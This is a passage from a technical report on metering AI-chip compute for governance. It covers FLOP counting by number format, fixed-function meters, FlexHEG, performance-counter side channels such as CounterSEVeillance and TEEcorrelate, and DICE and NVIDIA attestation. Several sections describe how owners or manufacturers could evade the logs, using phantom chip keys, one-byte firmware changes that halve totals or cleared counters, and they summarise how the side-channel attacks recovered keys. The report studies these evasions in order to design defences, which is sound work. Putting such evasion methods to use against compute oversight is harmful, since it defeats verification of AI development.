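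Counting the cycles in which tensor cores are busy avoids the question of tile size, but the number format then matters. Formats with fewer bits allow more operations per cycle. The table follows from the chip specifications that Pedersen and colleagues give:

| Number format | FLOP per SM per busy cycle, H100 | Same, GB200 (Blackwell) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TF32 (reduced-precision 32-bit) | 2,048 | 4,096 |
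| FP16 and BF16 (16-bit) | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 8,192 | 16,384 |
| NVFP4 (4-bit) | not supported | 32,768 |

An H100 has 132 SMs, each of which can do 4,096 FP16 FLOP per clock cycle, and a tensor-core clock of 1.83 GHz, so it can do 132 × 4,096 × 1.83 × 10⁹ FLOP/s in FP16, or about 10¹⁵.

The busy-cycle counter that Pedersen and colleagues used does not distinguish between number formats. If the chip in the sample entry had used FP8 instead of FP16, the same reading would represent 2.88 × 10¹⁸ FLOP instead of 1.44 × 10¹⁸. Developers also switch formats within a project. One training run on 6,144 GPUs mixed BF16, FP8 and NVFP4 but used only BF16 during some debugging periods. A useful log would therefore need a separate count for each format. Existing chips partly provide this, and *Penrose* (2025) lists separate A100 counters for floating-point and integer tensor operations. A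 threshold defined strictly in floating-point operations would leave out the integer operations.

Even a perfect count by format leaves a regulator with decisions to make about what belongs in the total:

- **Padding.** GPUs process matrices in fixed tiles and fill the last tile with zeros. A matrix with 4,100 rows and tiles of 256 rows takes 17 tiles, equivalent to 4,352 rows, or 6% more work. For matrices of at least 4,096 rows and columns, Pedersen and colleagues found that padding typically added 2–5%, and at most about 12%. For very small matrices it could add more than half.
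- **Repeated work.** Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later. The software for one run on 256 GPUs ignored this and reported 26% of peak. Including it raised the figure to 33%, close to the 34% from the counters.
- **Sparsity.** Since Ampere, NVIDIA's tensor cores can skip half the multiplications in a matrix if two of every four neighbouring values are zero. Counting the whole tile gives twice as many FLOP as counting only the multiplications that the circuits carried out.

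Work outside the tensor cores matters less in ordinary training. Pedersen and colleagues cite an estimate that matrix multiplication makes up 99.8% of the FLOP in one layer of a typical language-model architecture. But the H100's general arithmetic units can also multiply matrices. They can do 256 FLOP per SM per cycle in 32-bit arithmetic, so a chip that used only those units could reach about 7% of its FP16 tensor peak with a tensor count of zero. A meter should therefore count operations on both the tensor cores and the general arithmetic units.

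### What a fixed-function meter would look like

The first design decision is the tap point, the place in the circuit where the meter picks up its signal. It should be impossible for the work to bypass, such as the signal that a tensor core has finished an instruction. Each SM would keep a small count and pass it on to a chip-wide total. The register holding this total would have an input for adding to the count and an output for reading it, but no input for overwriting or clearing it. The logging firmware would never need to reset the register because it works from the difference between two readings. O'Gara and colleagues would also like secure meters to cover memory transfers, traffic leaving the chip and total instructions.

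A register that nobody can reset has to be large enough for the life of the chip. A 64-bit register can count to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so if it counted single operations at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it would overflow after about 5.1 hours. (The register in the sample entry lasted six years because it counted instructions of 4,096 FLOP and the chip ran at 40% of its peak.) If the meter instead added one for every 2²⁰ FLOP, roughly a million, the same register would last about 600 years. A small extra counter would track the incomplete unit, and switching off the chip would lose at most that unit, about a nanosecond of work.

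The total must also survive a loss of power. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is too slow to update at every step, and frequent writing wears it out. O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping the count in fast memory and copying it to flash at intervals, perhaps once an hour. A capacitor would store enough energy for a final copy if the power failed. They also consider rounding the count up every time the chip starts. With hourly copies, an H100 running at its FP16 peak could lose at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP from the count. Adding that amount after each unexpected shutdown would make the logged total too high, but never too low for FP16 work.

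### A precedent from Intel

Intel has built something similar for commercial reasons. Intel On Demand, formerly called Software Defined Silicon, lets customers activate extra CPU features with a licence. Linux kernel documentation (2022) describes a "meter certificate" that holds utilisation figures only for the features a customer has activated, not for the CPU's arithmetic in general. *Add meter certificate support* (Box, 2022) contributed the Linux code for reading the certificate, to support what Intel calls the On Demand "consumption model", which presumably means charging by use.

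Software on the host reads the meter certificate by sending a command through a mailbox, a channel for exchanging messages with the On Demand hardware. Linux presents the result as a read-only file that only an administrator can open, and its interface includes no command for resetting the meter. The CPU's hardware authenticates a licence before it activates a feature, but the Linux documentation does not explain how Intel would authenticate a meter certificate after it had left the CPU. The word "certificate" suggests that it is signed, but without a signature the read-only file would give little protection, because the host's administrator could alter a copy.

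It is unclear whether Intel still sells On Demand in late 2026, and continued Linux support would not prove that it does, since drivers often outlast products. On Demand does show that a major chipmaker could build a usage meter and a dedicated way to read it when it had a commercial reason. It is much weaker evidence that such a meter would withstand tampering by a government that owned the chip, because Intel designed On Demand for paying customers.

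### Three proposed designs

Ansari distinguishes three architectures for metering AI chips. The cheapest repurposes the existing performance counters, but it would need new firmware to reserve the necessary slots, fix which events are counted and refuse reset requests. Petrie and Aarne consider firmware and software changes the fastest to deploy, but on NVIDIA's chips GSP-RM would probably remain in the trusted computing base (TCB).

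The second architecture spreads small security blocks across the chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, designed these primarily to stop unauthorised use. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as part of an addition circuit or a switch that routes data. It works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and the function it controls is blocked.
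2. The block generates a random number and sends it to an authority, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authority signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the function stops until a new licence arrives.

A block needs about 9,000 logic gates to check signatures, or roughly 40,000 transistors in all. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of its transistors. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control. Ansari sees this redundancy as the design's strength, but sees a weakness in spreading the blocks across the chip without a single tamper-proof boundary around them.

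The security blocks are a poor source of log entries, though. An authority could add up the licences it had issued to calculate the most a chip could have done, but not how much it did, because any unused allowance disappears when the power goes off. One "operation" might also be the routing of a data packet, which has no fixed value in FLOP. And in Petrie's main design the blocks store only a public key, so they can check a licence but cannot sign a record.

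The third architecture is the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG, from Petrie and Aarne. It puts the AI chip and a small auxiliary processor, called the guarantee processor, inside an enclosure that reveals or responds to tampering. Outsiders can inspect the guarantee processor's design. In the more secure version, all data and instructions going to and from the AI chip pass through a component called the interlock, which the guarantee processor can read directly. The guarantee processor can then track how chips contribute to one another's work and produce signed statements about the total.

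FlexHEG needs a local FLOP count. Petrie and Aarne suggest getting it from performance counters, analysis of the programs sent to the chip, or an estimate based on power use. If the guarantee processor relied on ordinary performance counters, it would inherit their weaknesses. It could check some of the chip's work by recalculating a random sample of the results. Matching the speed of a single SM on a Blackwell chip would take about 1/192 of that chip's computing power, which is a lot for a small security processor but may be feasible.

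The overhead depends on where the interlock goes. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links to other GPUs would take the equivalent of 3% of its computing power, and encrypting all traffic to its main memory about 11%. They would use dedicated encryption circuits, and they guess that developers would normally tolerate a 1–2% rise in total cost, or 5% to satisfy regulations. Ansari points out that nobody has published how much the interlock would slow the chip down, and that a single guarantee processor creates a single point of failure.

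Building FlexHEG into new chips would also take the longest. Petrie and Aarne's estimates for redesigning chips and displacing older ones add up to 3.7 to 7.9 years. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, which is why they were interested in add-on versions. One would replace a server's network card with one containing the guarantee processor. This could be ready sooner, but data that GPUs exchanged over their direct links would bypass the card.

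Ansari would keep repurposed counters for cooperative domestic settings and use enclosed guarantee processors for international verification. This division is sensible, but it leaves out the component that would help the guarantee processor most, a fixed-function meter inside the AI chip that could supply it with a protected count. The meter would be small next to the rest of FlexHEG, though only the chip's manufacturer could add it.

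### Would a fixed meter become obsolete?

The main objection to a fixed meter is that AI hardware keeps changing. NVIDIA's tensor cores began with FP16 on Volta. Ampere added BF16 and TF32, Hopper added FP8, and Blackwell added a 4-bit format. A meter designed for Volta would have no category for most of the work developers do today.

But a meter is part of a particular chip, and that chip's circuits are just as fixed. A Volta GPU, for example, cannot gain FP8 tensor cores. If software imitates a new format on an old chip, the chip still runs its built-in operations, and the meter can count those. The manufacturer would have to design and test a new meter for each generation, which costs money and gives a verifier more to inspect, but older meters would still work on their own chips.

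The rules are more likely to change during a chip's life. A regulator might decide to exclude repeated work, give 4-bit operations less weight, or pay more attention to memory traffic. The safest response is for the meter to record separate raw counts for each format and type of unit, and for the verifier to convert them into FLOP with a published table. The verifier could then apply a new table to old entries as well. This would not help if a new rule depended on something the meter had never counted, which is a good reason to count memory and network traffic from the start.

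A design error in the fixed meter would be harder to deal with, because nobody can patch the circuit. Weaver and colleagues think some of the overcounting they found came from mistakes in the hardware that classifies instructions. A verifier could correct for a consistent error of that kind, but not for a type of work the designers forgot to connect to the meter. It would therefore be worth keeping the configurable monitors alongside the fixed meter, so that engineers could run known workloads during testing or an inspection and compare the two counts. The signed log would use only the fixed meter's count.

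## Can counters stay on without leaking what the chip is computing?

The H100's most protected mode, confidential computing, turns off all the chip's performance counters, so a log cannot use them in that mode. Nertney and Mandakolathur present this as a defence against side-channel attacks, in which an attacker works out a secret from a by-product of the computation, such as its timing or the number of events it triggers.

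A company that trains a model in confidential mode therefore leaves no count, and it may have chosen the mode for ordinary commercial reasons. The mode also has little effect on speed. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports that turning on confidential computing reduced throughput by between 1.0% and 7.5% when NVIDIA ran a large language model on a Blackwell system. Outside confidential mode, NVIDIA's DCGM reads the counters continuously with little overhead, so overhead is not the obstacle to counting. DCGM's readings do go blank when an engineer pauses it to run another profiling tool.

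### The developer mode

The H100 also has a mode called CC-DevTools, which keeps the counters on so that programmers can tune their code for confidential computing. NVIDIA's descriptions of it differ: Nertney and Mandakolathur write that all the encryption paths stay enabled, while NVIDIA's announcement of the H100's confidential modes describes the security protections as disabled. *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023) offers a way to reconcile the two, in which the driver sends data by the same routes as in confidential mode but the protections are off. A log made in this mode would have counters, but the customer would lose the protection that confidential computing is meant to provide, and the host might regain access to the registers.

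Even the profiling support is partial. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* page for Nsight Compute, a tool that examines individual GPU programs, says the tool cannot profile in any confidential computing mode. The H100 announcement says only that a different tool, Nsight Systems, will work in the developer mode.

The owner cannot easily hide which mode a chip is in. The host writes the chosen mode to a memory chip on the board, and it takes effect at the GPU's next reset, which also wipes the GPU's memory and session keys. The GPU's attestation report then shows whether confidential computing is on, off or in developer mode. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud present this as a way for customers to check that a cloud company has set up the GPU correctly. A verifier could use the same report to learn that the counters were off, and then count the chip as having run at its peak rate. For an hour of FP16 work,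 that would be 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, two and a half times the figure in the sample entry. The verifier would also need a record of resets, because a chip could switch modes and switch back between two reports.

Blackwell's counters are also off in full confidential mode, according to the August 2025 edition of Nertney and Mandakolathur's paper, which covers both generations. Blackwell's improvements are in other areas, such as encrypting the direct links between up to eight GPUs. For Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, NVIDIA advertises confidential computing across a whole rack of 72 GPUs, but it is unclear whether any counters stay on in that mode.

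### How a count gives away a secret

Suppose a program checks a six-digit password one digit at a time and stops at the first wrong digit. Anyone who can see how many steps the program took knows how many digits were right. They can then find the digits one by one, in at most 60 guesses instead of a million.

On an AI chip, the secret at risk may be the model itself. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes Leaky DNN, an attack by one customer on another who shares the same GPU. Delays as the chip switches between the two can reveal the types and order of the layers in the victim's neural network. NVIDIA has already restricted access to its counters in response to such research. According to its *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM* page, ordinary users may lose access to the counters after a driver update, following a security notice about the GPU side-channel paper *Rendered Insecure*.

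The most precise demonstration comes from CPUs. AMD's SEV-SNP isolates confidential virtual machines from the host but lets the host read the performance counters. AMD argued that the counters could help identify which program was running, but that customers' secrets are usually in their data, not their code. In *CounterSEVeillance* (2025), Gast, Weissteiner and colleagues tested that assumption on a fully patched AMD server. Of the 335 kinds of event they examined, the host could see activity in 228 while a confidential virtual machine was running.

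The attacker in these tests controls the host and knows which cryptographic software the customer uses. Since the host decides when the virtual machine runs, it can interrupt the machine after almost every instruction and see what that instruction added to the counters. Gast and colleagues recovered a complete 4,096-bit RSA private key by watching the customer's software produce a single signature. The attack worked on all ten keys they tried and took an average of 428.9 seconds per key.

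They also guessed a six-digit one-time password before it expired in all 50 trials, taking 31.1 guesses on average. In 74 of 86 trials, they needed only one login check and less than a second to recover the longer key that generates such passwords. Another of their attacks relied on whether a division took seven clock cycles or eight. Earlier researchers could not detect that difference by timing alone on the same generation of processor.

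The simplest fix is to hide the counters from the host. Intel does this in TDX, its equivalent of SEV-SNP, by swapping the counters' contents whenever a virtual machine starts or stops. AMD plans something similar, though *TrEEStealer* (2026) reports that it is not yet broadly deployed. But cloud companies, as Gast and colleagues acknowledge, have good reasons to want the counters, which they use for billing, distributing work between machines and catching customers who mine cryptocurrency against the rules. A verifier who wants a usage log has a similar need for them.

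### Blurring the readings

*TEEcorrelate* (Weissteiner, Rauscher et al., 2025) proposes a compromise that would let the host keep its counters. The counters the host sees would change only after the virtual machine had completed a batch of instructions, one million by default. Interrupting the machine after each instruction would then reveal nothing new until the batch was full. Each interrupt from the host would also lengthen the batch, so the host could not fill it with predictable work of its own.

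The processor would also add a random error of up to 1,024 events in either direction to each value, but would never let the reported value go down. It would calculate each value from the true running total, so the errors would not accumulate. After a billion events, the reported value would be within about 0.0001% of the true total.

An attacker can average out random errors by repeating the attack. With the default settings, Weissteiner and colleagues calculate that it would take about 166,000 repetitions to tell, with 81% confidence, whether a counter had risen by one. Doubling the permitted error would quadruple that number. They applied this to the earlier attacks:

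| Secret | Time with exposed counters | Estimated time with TEEcorrelate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RSA-4096 private key | 7.15 minutes | 824.6 days |
| Six-digit one-time password | 18 seconds | 34.7 days |
| Key that generates the passwords | 0.58 seconds | 285.4 days |

The estimates assume an attacker with perfect control over the virtual machine, so a real attack would probably take longer. Since a one-time password expires after 30 seconds, a delay of 34.7 days protects it completely. But an RSA key can stay in use for years, and its safety would depend partly on the customer noticing more than two years of interruptions to the machine.

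Nobody has yet built a processor that works this way, so the overhead is also an estimate. Weissteiner and colleagues used published instruction timings to calculate an overhead of 954 clock cycles for six counters each time a batch fills up, or at most 0.09% of running time.

The scheme does not cover counters that several processor cores share. It also gives little or no protection when a secret changes a count by thousands of events, which is a serious limitation for AI chips. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 34 million tensor instructions of 4,096 FLOP each, and noise of 1,024 would be 0.003% of that count. Noise on this scale could protect a cryptographic key, but it would do almost nothing to hide the size of a neural network's layers. A usage log would have to protect layer sizes by reporting less often.

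### A reading every microsecond or a total every hour

The chip in the sample entry does 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If it reported its count every microsecond, that one matrix multiplication would span about 340 readings. Anyone with the readings could see when each multiplication began and ended, estimate its size and count the layers from the repeating pattern. The log would also grow by 3.6 billion readings per chip per hour, or 29 GB at eight bytes each.

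An hourly total combines the equivalent of about ten million such multiplications into one number. An H100 running at its FP16 peak completes fewer than 2⁵⁰ of these tensor instructions in an hour, so the count holds at most 50 bits of information, even if a program on the chip deliberately varies its workload to send out a hidden message. Hourly counts from 10,000 chips over 29 days could carry at most about 43 MB, whereas the weights of a large model can take up hundreds of gigabytes. Keeping a separate count for each number format would multiply the limit by the number of formats.

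If the logger rounded each total to the nearest 10¹⁶ FLOP, an entry would carry even less information, fewer than nine bits. The logger could carry the remainder over to the next hour, as TEEcorrelate effectively does, so that rounding errors never built up.

Leakage also depends on who can read the counter between entries. The attacks on AMD's processors worked because the host could read the counters at any time. *HPCCFA* shows how to prevent this on a RISC-V processor. Only a small trusted program can configure the counters, and it runs them only while the protected code is running. A usage logger could have similarly exclusive access, with the host receiving only the signed hourly entry. On NVIDIA's existing chips, this would require changing confidential mode. New firmware might not be enough, because the hardware appears to enforce the shutdown of the counters.

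In a cloud, the host would receive the log entries about a customer's work. If entries were hourly, a malicious host could stall the customer's machine so that a whole hour contained only one small piece of computation, and the entry would reveal the count for that piece alone. TEEcorrelate avoids this problem by defining its batches by completed instructions rather than seconds. A logger could do the same by holding back any count below a set minimum and adding it to a later entry. Encrypting the count for the verifier would also work, but few governments would let their chips send a rival messages that the governments themselves could not read.

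### What the owner would still give away

Under an international agreement, the secrets belong to the chip's owner and the verifier is the outsider. The verifier does not control the host, so it cannot interrupt the chip after every instruction, but it receives millions of entries and can compare them.

Hourly totals would show when a training run started, when it stopped and how often it crashed. Chips whose counts rose and fell together would probably be working on the same run, which would give away the run's size. Dividing the counts by the chips' peak rate would show how efficiently the developer used its hardware, which many companies would consider a trade secret. Separate counts for each number format would reveal more. In the run on 6,144 GPUs that Pedersen and colleagues described, the hours with only BF16 work would have shown when the developers were debugging.

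The total can also reveal facts about the model when someone combines it with other information. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A rival who knew that a model had 200 billion parameters and took 10²⁵ FLOP to train could infer that the developer had used about 8 trillion tokens.

Some of this disclosure is unavoidable, since a verifier has to know the total compute to enforce a limit on it. Hourly counts are detailed enough to enforce a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and daily totals might be too. The reason to collect more detail is that a total does not show what the compute was used for. A developer that claims to use 80% of its machines to answer users' queries could produce the same hourly counts by training on all of them. Readings taken every second might reveal the regular rhythm of training, but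 they would also reveal more about how the developer trains.

As a compromise, the chip could keep the finer readings in its own protected memory and put only their hash in the signed entry. If the totals looked suspicious, inspectors could request the readings for a few hours of their choosing and check them against the hash. One reading per second would take up about 250 MB per chip per year, which is a manageable amount. However, anyone who broke into the logger would find a detailed record of how the chip's owner trains its models.

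## How does a verifier know which chip and which firmware signed an entry?

To rely on a valid signature from chip A7-0412, the verifier must also know that the key belongs to a real chip and that only the agreed logging firmware could have used it. Certificates are the usual evidence for both. A certificate is a short document containing a public key and details about the key's holder, signed with someone else's private key. The private key that matches one certificate's public key can sign the next certificate, forming a chain from a root certificate the verifier already has. The manufacturer normally controls the root.

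### How a chip gets its identity

A device identity key comes from a secret stored in the chip's fuses, tiny links that the manufacturer can set only once. Either the manufacturer generates the secret outside the chip and writes it to the fuses at the factory, or the chip generates it internally.

Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, a guide to implementing the DICE standard, describes both methods. In the first, the manufacturer generates a secret and a certificate in a controlled environment, writes them to the chip and destroys its copy of the secret. Google likes this method because no factory needs its own certificate authority to sign certificates. But a manufacturer that secretly kept a copy of the secret could calculate the chip's private keys and sign false entries that no cryptographic check would distinguish from the chip's own.

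In the second method, the chip combines two random values of at least 256 bits each into a secret. One value comes from inside the chip and the factory injects the other. The factory reads out only the public key and issues a certificate for it. A manufacturer that kept the injected value would still not know the secret unless it had designed the chip with a predictable random number generator or a hidden way to read the fuses. Gu and colleagues' account of the H100's fused key does not say whether NVIDIA ever had a copy.

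Even if real chips generate their own secrets, a manufacturer could create a key pair on an ordinary computer and issue a normal certificate for it. A chip owner who colluded with the manufacturer could register this key in place of a real chip's and use it to sign low usage totals every hour, while the real chip's training of a model went unrecorded.

Google's profile includes a third method that would make phantoms especially easy to create. The manufacturer keeps a database with a hash of every chip's public key, and an online authority issues certificates for those keys on request, without asking for proof that anyone holds the private key. Adding a phantom would take one new line in the database. However, Google mentions that giving the authority the whole list would reveal how many devices exist, which a company may dislike but a verifier trying to account for every chip would find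 useful.

Intel could forge its CPUs' attestation reports without knowing the key that normally signs them. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a security company's evaluation of Intel CPUs and H100s on Google's cloud, describes two secrets in each CPU's fuses. Intel keeps one in its own secure hardware and does not store the other. The CPU derives its attestation key from the secret that Intel does not have, but Intel can derive the private key that certifies the attestation key. Intel could therefore re-sign an altered report without breaking the certificate chain. CENSUS considers this unlikely, but a government could order a company to do it.

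The order might not need to reach headquarters. For a security chip in its network switches, NVIDIA describes a separate certificate authority for each manufacturing facility, which certifies devices directly. Someone who controlled one of these authorities could create phantoms, although each phantom's certificate would show which authority had issued it.

Inspectors can guard against phantoms by asking each chip to sign a fresh random number while it is disconnected from other machines. The verifier then accepts entries only from chips whose identity keys the inspectors have collected. The test would not detect a copied secret, because the real chip would still pass.

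### How DICE ties a key to firmware

A fixed identity key shows which chip signed an entry but not what code was running. DICE makes the signing key depend on the code. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) defines the first step, and Google's profile repeats it for each later stage of start-up. For a chip whose bootloader starts the logging firmware, a simplified version is:

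- C₁ = HMAC(UDS, H(bootloader))
- (private₁, public₁) = KeyPair(C₁)
- C₂ = HMAC(C₁, H(logging firmware))
- (private₂, public₂) = KeyPair(C₂)

UDS is the unique device secret in the fuses, and H is an ordinary hash. HMAC is a hash that also takes a secret as input. Nobody can calculate its output without the secret or recover the secret from the output. C₁ and C₂ are the derived secrets, which the standard calls compound device identifiers. KeyPair always produces the same pair of keys from the same secret. Manufacturers may instead use H(UDS ‖ H(bootloader)), which hashes the two values joined end to end, but the standard notes that HMAC protects the UDS better.

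The order of events matters as much as the formulas:

1. After a reset, code in the boot ROM reads the UDS, hashes the bootloader and calculates C₁.
2. It derives another key pair from the UDS itself and uses it to sign a certificate containing public₁ and the bootloader's hash. The manufacturer certified this UDS key pair at the factory.
3. It blocks access to the UDS until the next reset, erases the private key it has just used, and starts the bootloader.
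4. The bootloader hashes the logging firmware, calculates C₂, and uses private₁ to sign a certificate containing public₂ and the firmware's hash. It then erases C₁ and private₁ and starts the logging firmware with C₂.

Suppose that someone changes the number of FLOP that the logging firmware counts for each tensor instruction from 4,096 to 2,048. In binary, this alters a single byte of the code, and it halves every total. The table uses invented values, shortened to four characters:

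| | Approved firmware | One byte changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H(bootloader) | 5b1e | 5b1e |
| public₁ | a3c8 | a3c8 |
| H(logging firmware) | 9c42 | e07d |
| public₂ | 71af | 2d90 |
| Latest certificate | 71af with hash 9c42, signed with private₁ | 2d90 with hash e07d, signed with private₁ |
| Is the hash on the verifier's list? | Yes | No |

With the altered firmware, the verifier still sees a genuine chip, an unbroken certificate chain and a valid signature on the entry. The only sign of the change is the hash e07d, which is not on the list of approved firmware. A verifier who checked signatures but not hashes would accept the halved total. The altered firmware cannot produce the approved version's signature, because it would need the private key that matches 71af. That key comes from C₁ and the hash 9c42, and the bootloader erased C₁ before the firmware started.

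Secure boot should already have blocked this firmware, since the change invalidates the manufacturer's signature. DICE is useful if an attacker gets past secure boot or if the manufacturer signed the altered version.

NVIDIA already sells a data-centre networking processor, the BlueField-3, with two such layers. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes two certificates that the device generates each time it starts. The first contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first replaceable firmware, and the second contains a hash of the main firmware. The device signs its attestation reports with the private key for the second certificate.

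A legitimate update also changes the key, so the verifier has to approve the new hash and connect the new key to the chip's earlier entries. The chip must carry its running total and sequence number across the update. For this purpose, Google's profile derives a second secret that leaves out the code's hash and so stays the same across versions. The logging firmware can use this secret to encrypt the stored values. With extra hardware, the encryption key can depend on the version number too, so newer firmware can read what older firmware stored but not the reverse. This would prevent an owner from reinstalling an old, flawed version to tamper with the current total.

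The standard lets the manufacturer choose how the UDS reaches the chip and notes that, depending on the method, the manufacturer or even the owner may know it. An owner who knew the UDS could forge entries, so a logging scheme would have to keep it from the owner. The standard also lets the manufacturer update the code that performs the first DICE step, and the derived secret does not reflect such updates. If a chip allows them, a verifier has to trust whoever controls them.

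### How NVIDIA's attestation works

The H100 exchanges attestation messages through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a common protocol for checking hardware components. DMTF, an industry association, maintains SPDM, and ISO/IEC published it as an international standard in February 2026. A requester requests certificates or firmware measurements, and a responder returns them. On an H100, the requester is part of NVIDIA's driver and the responder runs on the GSP.

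In an SPDM exchange, the two sides first agree on a version and cryptographic algorithms. The requester can then send commands to the device. Among the commands that NVIDIA (2025) lists for its networking devices, GET_CERTIFICATE retrieves the certificate chain, CHALLENGE makes the device prove that it holds its private key, and GET_MEASUREMENTS requests signed firmware measurements. The requester includes a nonce, a random number used only once, and the device signs it along with its answer, so nobody can pass off an old answer as new.

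Gu and colleagues traced the H100's attestation through NVIDIA's software. It goes as follows:

1. The verifier collects five certificates: the root, model, provisioner, device identity and attestation certificates. Each of the first four contains the key that signed the next. The driver supplies the first three and the GPU supplies the last two. Since someone may have tampered with the driver, the verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy.
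2. The verifier checks the signatures and asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
3. The verifier requests an attestation report. The GPU returns 64 measurement records, most of the content of which is hashes, along with the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware in the card's flash memory. It signs the report with its attestation key.
4. The verifier downloads two reference manifests from NVIDIA, one for that driver version and one for that VBIOS version. A manifest is a signed list of the values that a correctly configured GPU should report. Each has its own certificate chain, which the verifier also checks.
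5. The verifier compares the records with the manifests. A single mismatch means that the GPU fails.

The GPU derives the attestation key from its fused secret and the hashes of specific firmware, as in DICE, so different firmware produces a different key. The GPU then certifies the attestation key with its device identity key. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the verifier also checks that the firmware identifier in the attestation certificate matches the one in the report. This prevents anyone from combining a certificate for one firmware version with a report about another.

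According to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, the records cover firmware, fuses that control debugging, the settings of the firewall between the GPU and the host, and the confidential computing mode. Some records stay the same until the next reset, while others can change as the GPU runs, and the user can request a new report at any time.

A genuine Hopper GPU can fail attestation after a legitimate repair. NVIDIA can switch off a faulty memory channel by permanently setting fuses, which changes the GPU's records, and older drivers do not recognise the change. An inspector would need a way to investigate such mismatches before accusing anyone of tampering.

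Every check also involves NVIDIA. Intel's attestation service, Trust Authority, can check GPU reports with its own verifier instead of sending them to NVIDIA, but it still needs manifests and revocation status from NVIDIA. When NVIDIA provides attestation, it collects the user's IP address and the GPU's unique identity, so it could learn which chips an inspectorate was examining. NVIDIA publishes the manifests for anyone to retrieve and their signatures remain valid, so a verifier could download them in advance. Revocation is harder to check offline because a saved answer may be out of date.

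### How to tie a usage entry to the chain

NVIDIA's report contains no usage total, so the host could present a genuine report beside a false total. Putting a hash of the total in the report's nonce field would not prevent this, even if the hash fits. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* specifies a 32-byte nonce for its networking processors, which is long enough for a common type of hash, but the GPU signs whatever nonce the requester supplies. Its signature would show only that the host had submitted the hash, and the host could have invented the total.

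The logging firmware therefore needs a key of its own. In Google's profile, a DICE key should only sign certificates, so the logging firmware would use private₂ to certify a separate log key, which would sign the entries. The firmware would have to keep both keys from all other code on the chip. If the GSP's large resource manager could use the log key, for example, the resource manager's hash would also have to be in the certificates.

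Intel similarly gives each PC chip its own certificate authority, which issues certificates to individual firmware applications. An application's keys depend partly on its security version number, and when Intel raises that number after an update, it revokes the older certificate. A chipmaker could treat the logger as one more application and retire flawed versions the same way.

The entry from A7-0412 would need three more fields, all of which the log key signs:

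| New field | What it tells the verifier |
| --- | --- |
| Hash of the log key's certificate | Which chip and which firmware produced the entry |
| Nonce from the verifier | The chip signed the entry after the verifier sent this number |
| Current configuration | Whether debugging was on, which mode the chip was in, and which events its counters recorded |

The configuration has to be current because the certificates describe the chip as it was at start-up, perhaps weeks earlier. A snapshot at 15:00 could still miss a setting that someone changed at 14:10 and restored at 14:50. To reveal such changes, a logger could include a flag that shows whether the counters' settings have changed since the previous entry. BlueField-3's report has similar flags, according to NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. They show whether anyone has applied a debug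 token, which unlocks debugging features, since the last reset. BlueField-3 returns these flags as plain values instead of hashes, so SPDM could probably carry a usage total as well.

The nonce also reduces the need to trust the chip's clock. Google's profile assumes that a chip has no reliable clock when it creates its certificates, and gives them dummy dates from 2018 to the end of 9999. If the verifier sends a nonce at 14:58 and receives the signed entry at 15:02, the chip must have signed it within those four minutes. If the verifier did the same an hour earlier, between 13:58 and 14:02, the two signatures are between 56 and 64 minutes apart, whatever the chip's clock shows. In a data centre with no internet connection, inspectors could bring a nonce and have the chip sign all its stored entries together. That would prove that the chip signed the collection during the visit, but the verifier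 would still have to trust the chip for the timing of each entry.

### What attestation cannot establish

Attestation identifies the code that a chip loaded, but that code may be wrong. If the approved firmware counted 2,048 FLOP for a 4,096-FLOP instruction, every chip would report half the work it did with that instruction, and every hash would still match. CENSUS describes a related problem on Google's cloud. Its team could match the hash of the firmware that starts a confidential virtual machine, but Google had not published the source code, so the team couldn't tell from the match what the firmware did.

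The hash also describes the code as it was when loaded. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that hardware prevents changes to the GPU's firmware between loading and the next reset. This protects the instructions, but a flaw in them could still let an attacker alter the data they work on, such as a stored total, without changing the hash. An attacker who extracts a signing key, as the TEE.fail researchers did with attestation keys in 2025, can sign entries without running the approved firmware.

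Attestation does not cover the firmware's inputs either, so the approved firmware would still sign the false total from the counter that someone cleared at 14:45.

The manufacturer decides what counts as approved. NVIDIA signs the firmware, certifies the chips, publishes the reference manifests and runs the revocation service. If a government compelled it to release logging firmware that undercounted, NVIDIA could sign that version and add its hash to a new manifest, and chips running it would pass every check. A verifier can reduce this risk by keeping its own list of accepted hashes and adding a new one only after independent experts have reviewed the firmware. It would then use NVIDIA's manifests as a second check, and could detect an unexpected release because the hash would not be on its list. The verifier would still depend on the manufacturer to certify only real chips and to keep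 no copies of their secrets.

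## Would a dedicated root of trust be a safer home for the meter?

If NVIDIA's GSP kept the log, a verifier would have to trust all the code on it, most of which has nothing to do with counting. A dedicated root of trust is a small processor with its own memory and keys that does little except check firmware and sign statements about it. Chipmakers already use several such designs, including the open Caliptra and OpenTitan and the proprietary AMD Platform Security Processor (PSP) and Microsoft Pluton.

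### Four designs

Caliptra is a block of circuits, with its own firmware, that a chipmaker builds into a larger chip. AMD, Google and Microsoft announced it in 2022, and NVIDIA joined soon afterwards. CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group, now hosts the project. The main specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, gives the block few functions so that many companies can use the design unmodified. The block should take up less than one square millimetre, or at most about 0.12% of an H100, which measures 814 square millimetres.

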